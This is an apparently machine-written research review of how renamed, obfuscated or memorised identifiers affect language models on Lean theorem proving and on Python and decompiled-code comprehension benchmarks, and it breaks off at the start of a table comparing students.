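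When a name is wrong, error messages help less than search. Lean's message indicates that `Int.toNat_add_of_nonneg` doesn't exist, but usually not that `Int.toNat_add` does, so the model has to guess again. In Klingner and colleagues' experiment, repeated correction scored on average 7.7 points higher than separate attempts on miniF2F, but 1.4 points lower on miniCTX. Results for individual models on miniCTX ranged from 22 points better to 24 points worse. With 50 problems and one correction run each, much of that variation could be chance.

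Yuan and colleagues found a clearer benefit from Lean's feedback when they kept the total number of attempts fixed. With up to three rounds of feedback, GPT-5.4 improved from 9.1% to 13.8% on MathAdv, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 5.0% to 7.5%. The feedback mostly helped the models fix local syntax and typing errors, and they then got stuck on the proof itself.

They also ran GPT-5.4 inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which could search the library and read its files. Codex had one attempt per problem and proved 21 theorems that plain GPT-5.4 had failed to prove in 32 attempts. Only seven of Codex's proofs contained a chain of three or more intermediate results. Most were short, which suggests that Codex often succeeded by finding a lemma that covered most of the proof.

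*daVinci-Prover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about search alone. It tested two models in the same proving environment, with Lean's feedback, both with and without a tool for searching Mathlib. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single run, averaged over three runs. FATE-M and FATE-H are two levels of the FATE benchmark, and FATE-H is the harder one.

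| Benchmark | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: without → with search | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 68.0 → 73.0 | 90.2 → 91.3 |
| FATE-M | 48.7 → 57.3 | 94.7 → 99.3 |
| FATE-H | 4.0 → 5.0 | 19.0 → 29.0 |
| PutnamBench | 3.0 → 3.4 | 18.9 → 22.8 |

Search helped in all eight comparisons. Both models gained most in algebra, where a proof is likely to need specialised lemmas. The weaker model gained little on the two hardest benchmarks, presumably because finding the right lemma doesn't help a model without a workable plan for using it. The gains can't come only from correcting names, since a search returns whole statements and may supply a fact missing from the model's own attempt.

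Tools also help when no Lean proof of the theorem is available to copy. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 771 theorems that had no public Lean version. The systems had to translate each theorem and its proof from English into Lean. Leanstral 1.5 produced a complete proof of the right statement for 3.0% of the theorems without tools and 12.6% with tools, though this comparison doesn't separate the effect of search from that of error messages.

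An experiment that renamed every lemma in Mathlib would be more informative if it also tested the model with a search tool. A pattern search matches the structure of a statement, so it would still find a renamed lemma and return its new name. If the model's score recovered with search, most of the loss would have come from having to recall names. If the score stayed low, the model would also have been using the names to understand the mathematics.

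### Lemmas that no training proof had used

The suspicion that provers do well only with lemmas they have seen in use dates back at least to 2023, when Kaiyu Yang and colleagues published *LeanDojo*. This toolkit came with a benchmark of nearly 100,000 theorems from Mathlib, which was then written in Lean 3. Yang and colleagues split the theorems into training and test sets in two ways, one with 2,000 test theorems chosen at random and the other with 2,000 whose human-written proofs each used at least one lemma that no proof in the training set used.

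The paper's own prover, ReProver, proposed one tactic at a time after retrieving lemmas that might be relevant. The table gives the percentage of test theorems proved.

| Prover | Random test set | Test set with unseen lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| ReProver | 51.2 | 26.3 |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 | 29.0 | 7.4 |
| `tidy` | 23.8 | 5.3 |

ReProver's score fell by almost half on the second test set, and `tidy`'s fell by more than three quarters. Because `tidy` is an ordinary Lean tactic that applies a fixed list of steps and learns nothing from training data, the second set must be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. One likely reason is that every theorem in it needs a specific lemma, while a random sample includes many theorems that general tactics can prove by themselves. ReProver may still have depended on lemmas it had seen, but we can't tell how much from these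 two scores.

Retrieval added 3.6 points on the random set and 3.1 on the set of theorems that needed an unseen lemma. These gains are similar, and neither is very large.

Later studies have found that specialised provers have trouble outside the mathematics they trained on. On miniCTX, Klingner and colleagues found that the March 2026 version of Leanstral and two Goedel provers scored more than 20 points below the next-worst model at pass@32. They suggest that these provers had adapted to benchmarks like miniF2F, which provide little context. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Goedel provers, which were designed for a different prompt and seem to have given nearly the same answer every time. The general models may also have had an advantage, because the sampled miniCTX problems have the names of Mathlib theorems, and a model released in 2026 could have seen their proofs.

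*MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this problem by testing models on lemmas that Mathlib seemed to lack. The researchers had GPT-5.1 read Mathlib files and propose useful facts that were missing, which produced 4,028 statements after filtering. The filter wasn't perfect. Of the six proved lemmas they submitted to Mathlib, the maintainers accepted three and rejected one because the library already covered it. Models had to prove the statements without searching the library, with two chances to correct errors.

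| Area | GPT-5.1, low reasoning | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | Solved by at least one of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational (analysis, sets, matrices) | 22.4% | 27.4% | 47.5% |
| Applied (probability, convexity) | 15.3% | 11.2% | 27.5% |
| Abstract (category theory, topology) | 18.6% | 8.2% | 30.9% |

Liu and colleagues say that GPT-5.1 often failed by citing lemmas that don't exist. Goedel-Prover, which they describe as fine-tuned on Mathlib, rarely did this, but it failed to construct the arguments that abstract topics require. They base this on reading a selection of proofs, not on a count. The scores are consistent with their account and suggest that knowing the library and building an argument are partly separate abilities. GPT-5.1 may also have had a small advantage because it wrote the statements.

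### Test problems in the training data

A model may also remember the test problem itself. miniF2F has been public since 2021. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) corrects errors in it and supplies a formal and an informal proof of every theorem. According to its documentation, developers should not train on the test half, and preferably not on the validation half.

Zhu and colleagues found 16 of the 244 problems in the test half (6.6%) in their own training data before filtering it. When searching for matches, they replaced all theorem names with a neutral one, so copies of a problem with different names would still match. Their filters removed only about 0.03% of the text, so a very small overlap was enough to include those 16 problems.

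That data came partly from public collections such as NuminaMath-LEAN, Lean Workbook and a dataset from the Goedel-Prover team. Developers who used these collections without careful filtering probably trained on some of the same problems. The effect on scores is probably modest. Even if a prover solved all 16 problems only because it had seen them, its score would rise by 6.6 points, and strong provers would solve most of them without having seen them. A finished model may have seen more than these 16, because Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen models whose earlier training data they didn't control.

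*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) changes all 244 test statements, including some of their numbers and variables. A model that relies on exact recall should do worse on the changed versions. But changing a number can also make a problem harder, so a lower score wouldn't by itself prove contamination.

Nobody seems to have published a similar count for PutnamBench. Most models were probably trained on some of the printed solutions to its problems, but the earlier provers still solved few of them. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solves 85.8% of miniF2F's test half in 32 attempts but 5.0% of PutnamBench, according to scores Zhu and colleagues collected.

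New competition problems give better evidence about stronger systems. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 88% of PutnamBench. In December 2025 it also solved 11 of the 12 problems from that month's Putnam competition, which were too new to be in its training data. Twelve problems are too few for a precise comparison, but the system should have done much worse on them if most of the 88% came from memorised solutions.

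### Names that give away the source

Many theorems in miniF2F and PutnamBench have names that identify the original problem. For example, `imo_1964_p2` is the second problem of the 1964 International Mathematical Olympiad, and `amc12a_2015_p10` is the tenth problem of a 2015 American competition. A whole-proof prover that was trained on the official solution could use the name to recall it.

No published experiment seems to have removed these labels and measured the effect. Olejniczak and colleagues kept them when they restated miniF2F, adding only a suffix such as `_v2`. Some newer benchmarks use labels that don't identify the textbook or exam, such as `ma_proofbench_11_85` from Pu and colleagues.

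The experiment would be easy to run, because changing a theorem's own name leaves the rest of the problem untouched. Each prover could attempt every problem under its real label, a neutral label such as `problem_17`, and the label of a different competition problem. A lower score with neutral labels would indicate that the real ones help. If wrong labels lowered scores more than neutral ones did, the model would have to be using the information in the label, not just reacting to an unusual name.

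The effect may be small, because a famous inequality is recognisable without its name. An unchanged score would therefore not show that the model had never seen the problem.

### Shortcut or skill?

Some people regard a prover's knowledge of Mathlib as a shortcut, and others as part of mathematical ability. One argument for calling it ability is that mathematicians constantly cite known results, and a proof is no worse for using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality without proving it. Guessing a lemma's name correctly also takes some understanding, since the model has to identify the fact it needs and the form that fact would take in Mathlib.

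Without knowing Lean's library, even a good mathematician can't write much Lean. Pu and colleagues asked GLM-5.1, a general model, to prove their 100 undergraduate theorems in ordinary language, and GPT-5.5 judged 90 of the proofs fully correct. When GLM-5.1 had to write the proofs in Lean, it proved only one of the 100 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. Part of that gap comes from syntax and types, and an AI grader can be too generous, but a gap this large means that skill with Lean and its library matters a lot.

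Citing a library lemma from memory is most reasonably called a shortcut when the score is supposed to predict performance on new mathematics. If Mathlib contains a lemma that nearly proves the theorem, a model can succeed by remembering one name, and the result shows little about whether it could have found the argument itself. Li tested provers without a library for this reason. Goedel-Prover scored much lower on abstract lemmas than on foundational ones, which suggests that the concern is justified.

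Both views can be right because they concern different uses of a prover. Whether the model remembers a lemma or derives it doesn't matter to someone who wants help with a proof in a well-covered area. But a high score on problems that Mathlib covers well can mislead someone who wants to know how a prover will handle new definitions.

Letting every model search the library would make the scores more informative for both purposes. Liu and colleagues banned search so that the quality of a search tool wouldn't affect the comparison, but they acknowledge that their test mixes reasoning with recall. Human experts using Mathlib, search tools and AI assistance proved 107 of 138 sampled statements that every model had failed to prove. The models may have failed on some of these because they lacked knowledge that a search would have supplied. The leading provers can now look lemmas up, so a test that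 forbids search measures a limitation they no longer have.

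## Python programs with four kinds of replacement name

Li's random strings removed each name's meaning and also made it harder to copy, so that experiment couldn't separate the two effects. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating them in *When Names Disappear*. They replaced the names in the same Python programs in four ways and tested four language models on the results. Although renaming doesn't change what a program does, all four models were on average worse at predicting the output of the renamed programs. Names that were hard to tell apart lowered accuracy the most, more than names with a false meaning.

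### One task needs names and the other doesn't

In one task, the model summarises what a program is for. One example is a Minesweeper game written as a class, a Python unit that bundles data with functions (called methods) that work on it. With the original names, such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`, GPT-4o recognised the game and described how a player wins. With the replacement names, it described line by line how the code updates a grid and never mentioned a game. The original names made the purpose clear, while the code reveals it only indirectly, so a human reader would probably do worse without them too.

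In the other task, the model reads a program and a test with the result missing, and must supply it. One function in the prompt doubles a string, then adds "b" at the front and "a" at the end, so "hi" becomes "bhihia". The code and the input fully determine the answer. The model needs names only to tell values apart, so any set of distinct names should work.

That makes output prediction resemble formal proof more than summarising does. But misspelling a variable in the working does less harm than in Lean, because the answer is a value, such as a number or a string, and the model can still get it right.

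The programs came from two collections, ClassEval and LiveCodeBench. ClassEval consists of classes that resemble everyday software, and its variable names have a median length of about eight characters. The LiveCodeBench programs are solutions to programming-contest problems, and their variable names have a median length of about two characters.

### The four kinds of name

Suppose that a function `add_all` adds up a list called `numbers` and keeps the running sum in `total`. The four kinds of renaming would produce something like this:

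| Kind of name | `add_all` | `numbers` | `total` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral placeholders | `method1` | `var1` | `var2` |
| Look-alike strings | `lllll1ll` | `llll1lll` | `lllll11l` |
| Words from another field | `adrenaline_fd` | `glucagon_d6` | `insulin_k3` |
| Misleading words | `compute_max` | `filename` | `smallest` |

Given the list 3, 5, the function returns 8 under every set of names. Look-alike strings and medical terms both remove the original meaning, but only the look-alike strings are hard to tell apart. If a model does much worse with look-alike strings than with medical terms, lost meaning can't be the whole reason.

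### Summaries lose information

GPT-4o graded the summaries against reference summaries, and Le and colleagues converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100. The scores after renaming combine results for the different kinds of replacement name.

| What was summarised | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, whole classes | 87.3 → 58.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 |
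| ClassEval, single methods | 65.9 → 44.6 | 56.0 → 48.1 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.4 → 70.1 | 77.5 → 78.2 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |

Scores for whole classes fell by between 11 and 29 points, while scores for LiveCodeBench's contest programs fell by only about three points on average. The purpose of a contest program is often clear from its algorithm. For example, one program turns a string into a palindrome by comparing the characters at opposite ends and writing the smaller one in both places. Summaries of this program stayed accurate after renaming.

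The drops in ClassEval scores show that names carry information, but they don't show that the models misuse it. If the reference summary mentions Minesweeper, an accurate description of only the grid operations will get a low grade. The combined scores also don't show whether missing names or false ones caused the drops.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, tested neutral and false names separately on somewhat older models. The model had to choose between the correct description of a program and the description of an unrelated one. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99.0% of the time, both with the original names and with neutral placeholders. When the names were borrowed from the unrelated program, its accuracy fell to 76.1%, and GPT-3.5's fell to 52.4%, where guessing would give 50%. False names can therefore lead a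 model to choose the wrong description, even if it does well with neutral names.

Shen and colleagues also ran a test in which the name shouldn't matter. They asked three models for the type of a variable, such as number or list, in 317 cases where nearby code determines the type. Renaming that one variable changed the models' scores by about three points at most, and no change was statistically significant. In the output prediction test they renamed much more than one variable, so the effect there might not be as small.

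### What happened to output prediction

For output prediction, Le and colleagues kept only programs with many branches and loops, which left 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. They told the models to work through each program step by step, and they report running every program five times. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Benchmark and model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Another field | Misleading words |
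|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ClassEval** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
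| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Scores fell in 31 of the 32 comparisons, which chance alone is unlikely to explain. But many of the individual falls are too small to interpret. Each of the 37 programs is worth 2.7 points, so most of the falls on ClassEval amount to no more than two programs. Running a program five times reduces the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't make up for having so few programs.

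The LiveCodeBench scores look like simple counts over 147 test cases and may not be averages over five runs. Each score equals a whole number out of 147, written as a percentage and cut off after one decimal place. For example, 82.9% is 122 out of 147, and 56.4% is 83 out of 147. Averages over 96 programs and five runs would almost never all fit that pattern. If there were 147 test cases, perhaps some of the 96 programs came with more than one test.

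### Confusable names or lost meaning?

On ClassEval, DeepSeek V3 lost almost nothing when names were replaced with medical terms or misleading words, but it lost 20.7 points, or about eight programs, with look-alike strings. This points clearly to the difficulty of telling names apart as the cause of the drop. If the look-alike strings broke eight programs and fixed none, a result that one-sided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

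To predict a program's output, the model has to track the value of each variable at each step. Two names that differ in one character out of eight may share most of their tokens, so the model can easily look up the wrong variable. It can then give the wrong output even if it follows the algorithm correctly.

DeepSeek V3 must have made these errors on mostly the same programs each time. If it had succeeded on each attempt independently with probability 69.3%, it would have solved about 97% of the programs within three attempts, but its pass@3 was only 73.8%. The renaming procedure always gives a program the same new names, so a particularly confusing pair could have caused trouble on every attempt. Look-alike strings may also take more tokens, as Li's random strings probably did, so some answers might have reached a length limit. Trying several sets of look-alike names for each program would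 help separate these explanations.

The other models' results fit this interpretation less well. On ClassEval, Llama 4 Maverick also did much worse with look-alike strings than with any other names. GPT-4o showed nearly the opposite pattern, losing 1.9 points with look-alike strings and 6.4 with placeholders, which are easier to read. Qwen3-Coder lost the most with misleading words.

On LiveCodeBench, look-alike strings lowered all four models' scores more than any other kind of replacement name. But medical terms, which are easy to tell apart, also lowered Llama 4 Maverick's score by 16.3 points, GPT-4o's by 10.8 and Qwen3-Coder's by 9.6. Each of these losses is at least two thirds of the model's loss from look-alike strings, so confusion between similar names can't explain most of the loss for these three models.

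Lost meaning doesn't explain it well either. Misleading words remove the correct meaning and add a false one, so they should do at least as much harm as medical terms. On LiveCodeBench, they lowered the four models' scores by an average of 3.2 points, compared with more than nine for medical terms. A misleading name may still contain useful information, since `compute_max` correctly suggests a function that returns a number. Code with misleading names also looks more like ordinary code than code full of medical terms does. Some of the drop in scores may therefore occur because the text is unlike the training data. Olejniczak and colleagues had the same effect in mind when they chose the least surprising wording of a theorem.

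### Do old answers come back?

Le and colleagues suggest another explanation. A model may have seen a benchmark program and its output during training, and a familiar name may trigger recall of that output. Renaming would then remove the trigger, and the model would have to work out the output from the code.

To test this, they had GPT-4o write new inputs that produced different outputs from the original inputs. They left out programs with few possible outputs, such as those that return only true or false. They counted how often a model gave the original output, which was wrong for the new input. The table shows the counts on LiveCodeBench.

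| Model | Original names | Look-alike strings | Misleading words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ClassEval, DeepSeek V3 gave two old answers and GPT-4o gave one with the original names, and neither gave any after renaming.

The drop from 13 to 2 is probably not due to chance. If an old answer were equally likely under either set of names, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. A split as uneven as 13 to 5 would occur about 10% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick's counts are even weaker evidence. These calculations assume that the old answers are independent, but a few programs could account for most of them if the counts include repeated runs.

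Look-alike strings also made GPT-4o less accurate on the original inputs. More mistakes should have led to more old answers by accident, but GPT-4o produced fewer old answers. This supports the idea that the original names helped it recall stored outputs.

However, a model can give an old answer without having memorized it. If the new input differs from the old one only in its last element, a model that skips that element may give the old output. Le and colleagues argue that a match by chance is very unlikely, which is true for a random guess but may not be for this kind of mistake. Repeating the count with made-up "old" inputs, which could not have been in any model's training data, would show how often this happens.

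Even if the old answers come from memory, recall seems to contribute little to the accuracy scores. Misleading words eliminated most of GPT-4o's old answers but lowered its accuracy on the original LiveCodeBench inputs by only 0.6 points. DeepSeek V3 gave no old answers on LiveCodeBench under any names, yet still lost 7.5 points with look-alike strings. Familiar names may help models recall a few stored answers, but this check doesn't show that losing that help caused the larger drops in accuracy. The check could also miss subtler uses of memory, such as recognising an algorithm and applying it correctly to the new input.

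### A benchmark of renamed classes

Le and colleagues released the renamed classes as ClassEval-Obf, a benchmark meant to test whether a model understands what code does without help from familiar names. They also recommend using new inputs, so that a model can't answer with a remembered output. Scores for each kind of name should be reported separately, because a low average could mean only that the model mixes up similar names.

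They write that performance drops are smaller on ClassEval-Obf than on ClassEval, and mostly between 3% and 7%. This comparison is unclear, because the drop is itself the difference between the two versions. In their main results for ClassEval, only six of the 16 changes are falls of 3 to 7 points.

### When models answer without working

Renaming seems to affect some models more when they have to answer immediately. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on predicting the output of programs, with names replaced by neutral placeholders among other changes. When the models answered directly, renaming lowered their LiveCodeBench scores by an average of 8.2 points.

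DeepSeek-V3 lost 16.4 points there, and 0.7 with placeholders when Le and colleagues told it to work step by step. GPT-4o lost 9.6 points when answering directly and 7.4 when working step by step. The two experiments used different selections of programs and perhaps different versions of DeepSeek-V3, so the comparison is rough. Still, a model that can't write out its working may have to guess what a function does from its name, which it can no longer do after renaming.

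On another benchmark, CRUXEval, renaming lowered scores by only 2.4 points. Its 800 short programs, written by a language model, all call their main function `f`, so there was less meaning to remove. Lam and colleagues attribute the larger loss on LiveCodeBench to its descriptive function names. Contest code can have informative function names, such as `makeSmallestPalindrome` in the palindrome program, even when its variables have uninformative names like `s` and `n`.

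Lam and colleagues tested step-by-step answers and reasoning models only on renaming combined with other changes, such as more complicated conditions and useless extra code. Three reasoning models, one of them at two reasoning settings, lost at most 1.8 points under this combination. But they wrote more, and DeepSeek-R1's average output on LiveCodeBench rose from 906 tokens to 1,618. Li similarly found that reasoning models replied more slowly while their accuracy barely changed, though in Lam's test the extra code must account for some of the extra tokens.

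The conference abstract for *CodeCrash* reports an average drop of 23.2%, much larger than the effect of names, but that figure also covers extra code and false comments inserted into the programs. A plausible but wrong hint in a comment lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on LiveCodeBench by 32 points, about twice as much as renaming did.

### Tests from 2026

Misleading names did more harm to small reasoning models. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) used 20 short Python and JavaScript functions. The paper shares one author with *When Names Disappear*, but its Le is a different person. The best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with uninformative names and 51.8% with misleading ones. SmolLM3-3B, the next best, scored 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. Both models lost more in JavaScript than in Python.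 The 50 students who had attempted the same functions in an earlier study scored about the same in all three conditions (40.5%, 38.7% and 38.0%).

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested much stronger models on CRUXEval. They replaced the variable names with common names from 50 large Python projects, which would be familiar and easy to read but usually irrelevant to the program. In separate tests, they rewrote the code without changing its behaviour, changed the inputs, or changed the prompt. In the new prompt, they told the model to track types and report any error the program would raise.

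| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.2% |
| Variable names | 75.8% | 98.4% | 93.9% |
| Form of the code | 76.4% | 95.8% | 87.9% |
| Inputs | 79.6% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Prompt | 76.2% | 99.4% | 97.1% |

(The last two rows cover 684 of the 800 programs, on which the unchanged scores are nearly the same as in the top row.)

GPT-5.2 lost 23 points after renaming, but it lost just as much when only the prompt changed and the names, code and inputs stayed the same. Lost meaning can't explain the second drop, so the first doesn't by itself show that the model depends strongly on names. GPT-5.2 may have memorised CRUXEval, which has been public since 2024, so thoroughly that any departure from the usual text makes recall fail. In that case, the names would be only part of the text the model needs for recall.

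An unnoticed difference between the runs could also be responsible. Spiess and colleagues used the companies' default settings and don't report how long each model reasoned. They found that the new prompt made GPT-5.2 predict errors that never happened, but only in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right.

Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by only 0.9 points with the new names, which was not statistically significant. At least one strong model can therefore trace short programs almost perfectly when the variable names are unrelated to the code. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on the stronger models released later in 2026, or with look-alike strings, which lowered the older models' scores the most.

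## Consistent renaming compared with scrambling in program code

The experiments so far changed names but kept the logic. Asjad (September 2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, also deliberately damaged the logic. If a model does just as well on the damaged program, it probably wasn't relying on what Asjad removed. Two models did about as well on the damaged programs, but their task was to suggest good variable names, which requires little of a program's logic.

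### Code that has lost its names

A compiler turns a C program into machine instructions, which don't need names like `count`. A decompiler turns the instructions back into readable C, but if the developer has removed the original names, it has to make up new ones. Asjad used the decompiler Ghidra, whose names give only a rough type or storage location. For example, `param_1` is an argument, `local_c` is a local variable stored in memory, and `iVar1` is a signed integer.

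Asjad had Claude Sonnet 5 replace these with descriptive names, then scored how close in meaning they were to the original names. The test used 25 textbook functions, such as one that counts vowels, and 20 new functions of similar difficulty. Asjad wrote the new functions after fixing the analysis plan and kept them private until the experiment was over, so the model can't have memorised them.

### Two ways to replace the names

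Suppose Ghidra produces these three lines, which add up the numbers in a list:

```
iVar1 = 0;
for (local_c = 0; local_c < param_2; local_c = local_c + 1)
  iVar1 = iVar1 + param_1[local_c];
```

Asjad's consistent renaming swaps the names around but uses the same new name for a variable everywhere, including in its declaration:

```
param_2 = 0;
for (param_1 = 0; param_1 < local_c; param_1 = param_1 + 1)
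  param_2 = param_2 + iVar1[param_1];
```

This is still the same program. The prefixes are now misleading, since `iVar1` is the list, but a reader can follow `param_1` through the loop and see that it is the counter.

Scrambling picks a random name separately for each occurrence:

```
local_c = 0;
for (param_1 = 0; iVar1 < local_c; param_1 = param_2 + 1)
  local_c = param_2 + param_1[iVar1];
```

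The loop now sets one variable, tests another and adds 1 to a third. Nobody can work out what this code computes, because the links between where a value is set and where it is used are gone. (Li's random strings in the Natural Number Game were different, because each name kept the same new spelling throughout.)

One measure of the damage is how many pairs of places that use the same variable in the original still have matching names. The example has 13 such pairs. Consistent renaming preserves all 13, while this scrambling preserves only three, about as many as expected by chance.

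### What the models lost

Asjad repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.6 Flash. The chance level in the table is the score a model's names get against the original names from a different function. Acceptable synonyms for the original names score about 0.43, so even a very good answer would score far below 1. In the last three rows, a positive number means the model's names became less similar to the originals.

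| | Textbook, Sonnet 5 | Textbook, Gemini | New, Sonnet 5 | New, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original names | 0.367 | 0.392 | 0.309 | 0.328 |
| Chance level | 0.257 | 0.255 | 0.237 | 0.223 |
| Loss from consistent renaming | −0.005 | −0.026 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| Further loss from scrambling | −0.003 | 0.015 | −0.020 | −0.002 |
| Total loss | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.001 | 0.008 |

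Both models did better than chance, even on the new functions, and none of the losses is statistically distinguishable from zero. Asjad concludes that the models' success does not measurably depend on Ghidra's prefixes or on the links between variables. Asjad attributes much of that success to naming habits the models learned in training, and calls the score that remains after scrambling a "memorization floor".

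That term is misleading for the new functions, because a model can't remember a function it has never seen. Asjad also acknowledges that the models may instead work out names from the operations. Scrambling leaves every loop, sum and constant in place. In the scrambled example, a variable starts at zero and a loop adds to it, so `total` and `i` are sensible guesses. Sonnet 5 called a variable in the vowel-counting function `vowel_count` even after scrambling, perhaps because the code still compared characters with the vowels. Testing this explanation would require changing the operations while keeping the names, which Asjad did not do.

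The experiment could also have missed a fairly large effect. Asjad claims only to rule out a contribution above 0.056 from the prefixes and links on the new functions. Sonnet 5 beat chance by 0.072 there, so they could account for up to about three quarters of that margin. Both models also answered without a chain of thought, so they had little opportunity to trace variables through the code.

The textbook functions provide weak evidence of memorisation. Sonnet 5 improved on Ghidra's names by 0.144 there and by 0.077 on the new functions, but a difference that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Asjad also wrote the new functions knowing the hypothesis, and may have unintentionally chosen names that were harder to guess.

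### A renaming mistaken for a scrambling

Asjad's program at first renamed identifiers consistently when it was supposed to scramble them. As a result, a full draft of the paper reported the effect of destroying the links, although every link was still there. An outside reader's comments led Asjad to find the mistake, and a count of the surviving pairs confirmed it. Asjad recommends that every such experiment report this kind of count.

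Other early results also changed. With 12 textbook functions, Ghidra's prefixes seemed to help Sonnet 5 by a statistically significant 0.054, but the effect disappeared with all 25. When Asjad reran the tests on the new functions with identical inputs, the smallest effect the tests could reliably detect rose from 0.039 to 0.056. Many of the renaming effects in other studies come from a few dozen problems and a single run, so they may be just as unstable.

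Commercial obfuscators often do something between renaming and scrambling. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) studied Java programs in which an obfuscator had given the same short name to unrelated things. In one example, a method called `first` and a field called `index` both became `b`. The program still works because the way the code uses each `b` determines which one it refers to, but a reader has to work that out too. The best of three models recovered the exact original name only 16.4% of the time, though many of its other guesses were reasonable, such as `getResource` for `getURL`.

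### Four tasks under worse and worse names

Shen and colleagues coined the term "lexical superstition" for giving too much weight to names. Their September 2026 study covered nine models and four main tasks, in addition to the tests of false descriptions and variable types. The models had to judge whether a description matched a program, find a program from a description, summarise a program in one sentence, or finish a partly written function. Each program appeared with its original names, with similar words, with neutral placeholders and with names borrowed from an unrelated program. The replacements overlap with the four kinds in *When Names Disappear*, but don't include look-alike strings.

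Scores generally fell as the names got worse. When GPT-4o-mini judged descriptions, its accuracy was 88.3% with the original names, 79.7% with placeholders and 67.9% with borrowed names. Most of its errors came from rejecting correct descriptions. With placeholders, it accepted 59% of the correct descriptions and none of the wrong ones. It could still choose the better of two descriptions with placeholders, so they had probably just raised its threshold for accepting a description.

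Performance fell most on code search. With borrowed names, the standard ranking score for CodeBERT, an older and smaller model, fell from 93 to 37. The drop is less surprising given that a search for "sort a list" works partly by finding programs that contain those words.

The function-completion task has a stricter test because the finished function must run and give the right results. The table shows the percentage of functions that passed.

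| Model | Original | Similar words | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

All four models scored higher with placeholders than with similar words, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 even scored slightly higher with placeholders than with the original names. This may be because a slightly wrong word can mislead a model in a way that a meaningless name like `var0` doesn't. Li proposed a similar explanation for why partly scrambled names might be worse than random ones.

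The large losses with borrowed names are harder to interpret, because the prompt contains only the beginning of a function and no description of its purpose. In one case, a function that computes the average distance of some numbers from their mean was renamed `even_odd_count`, and GPT-3.5 completed it with code that counts even and odd numbers. This contradicts the function's first line, but a programmer might also trust the name over that line. Shen and colleagues' test of variable types is fairer, and renaming made little difference there.

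Shen and colleagues also tried warning the models that names might be wrong and telling them to replace the names with placeholders before answering. This reduced the losses from borrowed names in several cases but never eliminated them.

### Summaries of programs in random order

Shen and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 summarise programs in which either the names or the whole text had been shuffled. They scored each summary by how closely its words and their order matched a reference summary.

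| What the model saw | Score |
|---|---|
| Original program | 18.75 |
| Names swapped consistently within the program | 16.88 |
| Placeholders | 14.97 |
| Names shuffled among all the places where a name occurs | 14.87 |
| All tokens in random order | 15.04 |

Summaries of a program with its tokens in random order scored about the same as summaries of an intact program with placeholder names. This makes the score a poor test of whether a model follows a program's logic. A model given a jumble containing `sort` and `list` can write a summary that shares words with the reference, and a correct summary in other words may score badly. Asjad's similarity score has a related weakness, because common names like `count` and `i` suit many functions. Shen and colleagues did not see a comparable pattern in their other tasks.

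They warn against concluding that the model treats code internally as an unordered bag of words, because their experiments measure only outputs and different internal processes could produce the same summary. They hypothesise that models learn strong associations between names and behaviour during training. Testing this would require looking inside the model, for example by changing its representation of a name and seeing whether the answer changes.

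### Do people have the same trouble?

The earlier comparison with 50 students used data from *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026). The students, all computer science undergraduates, each predicted the outputs of 12 short functions in a supervised room, without help from a computer. Their overall accuracy was nearly constant, but the results for the two programming languages went in opposite directions.

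| Names | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|
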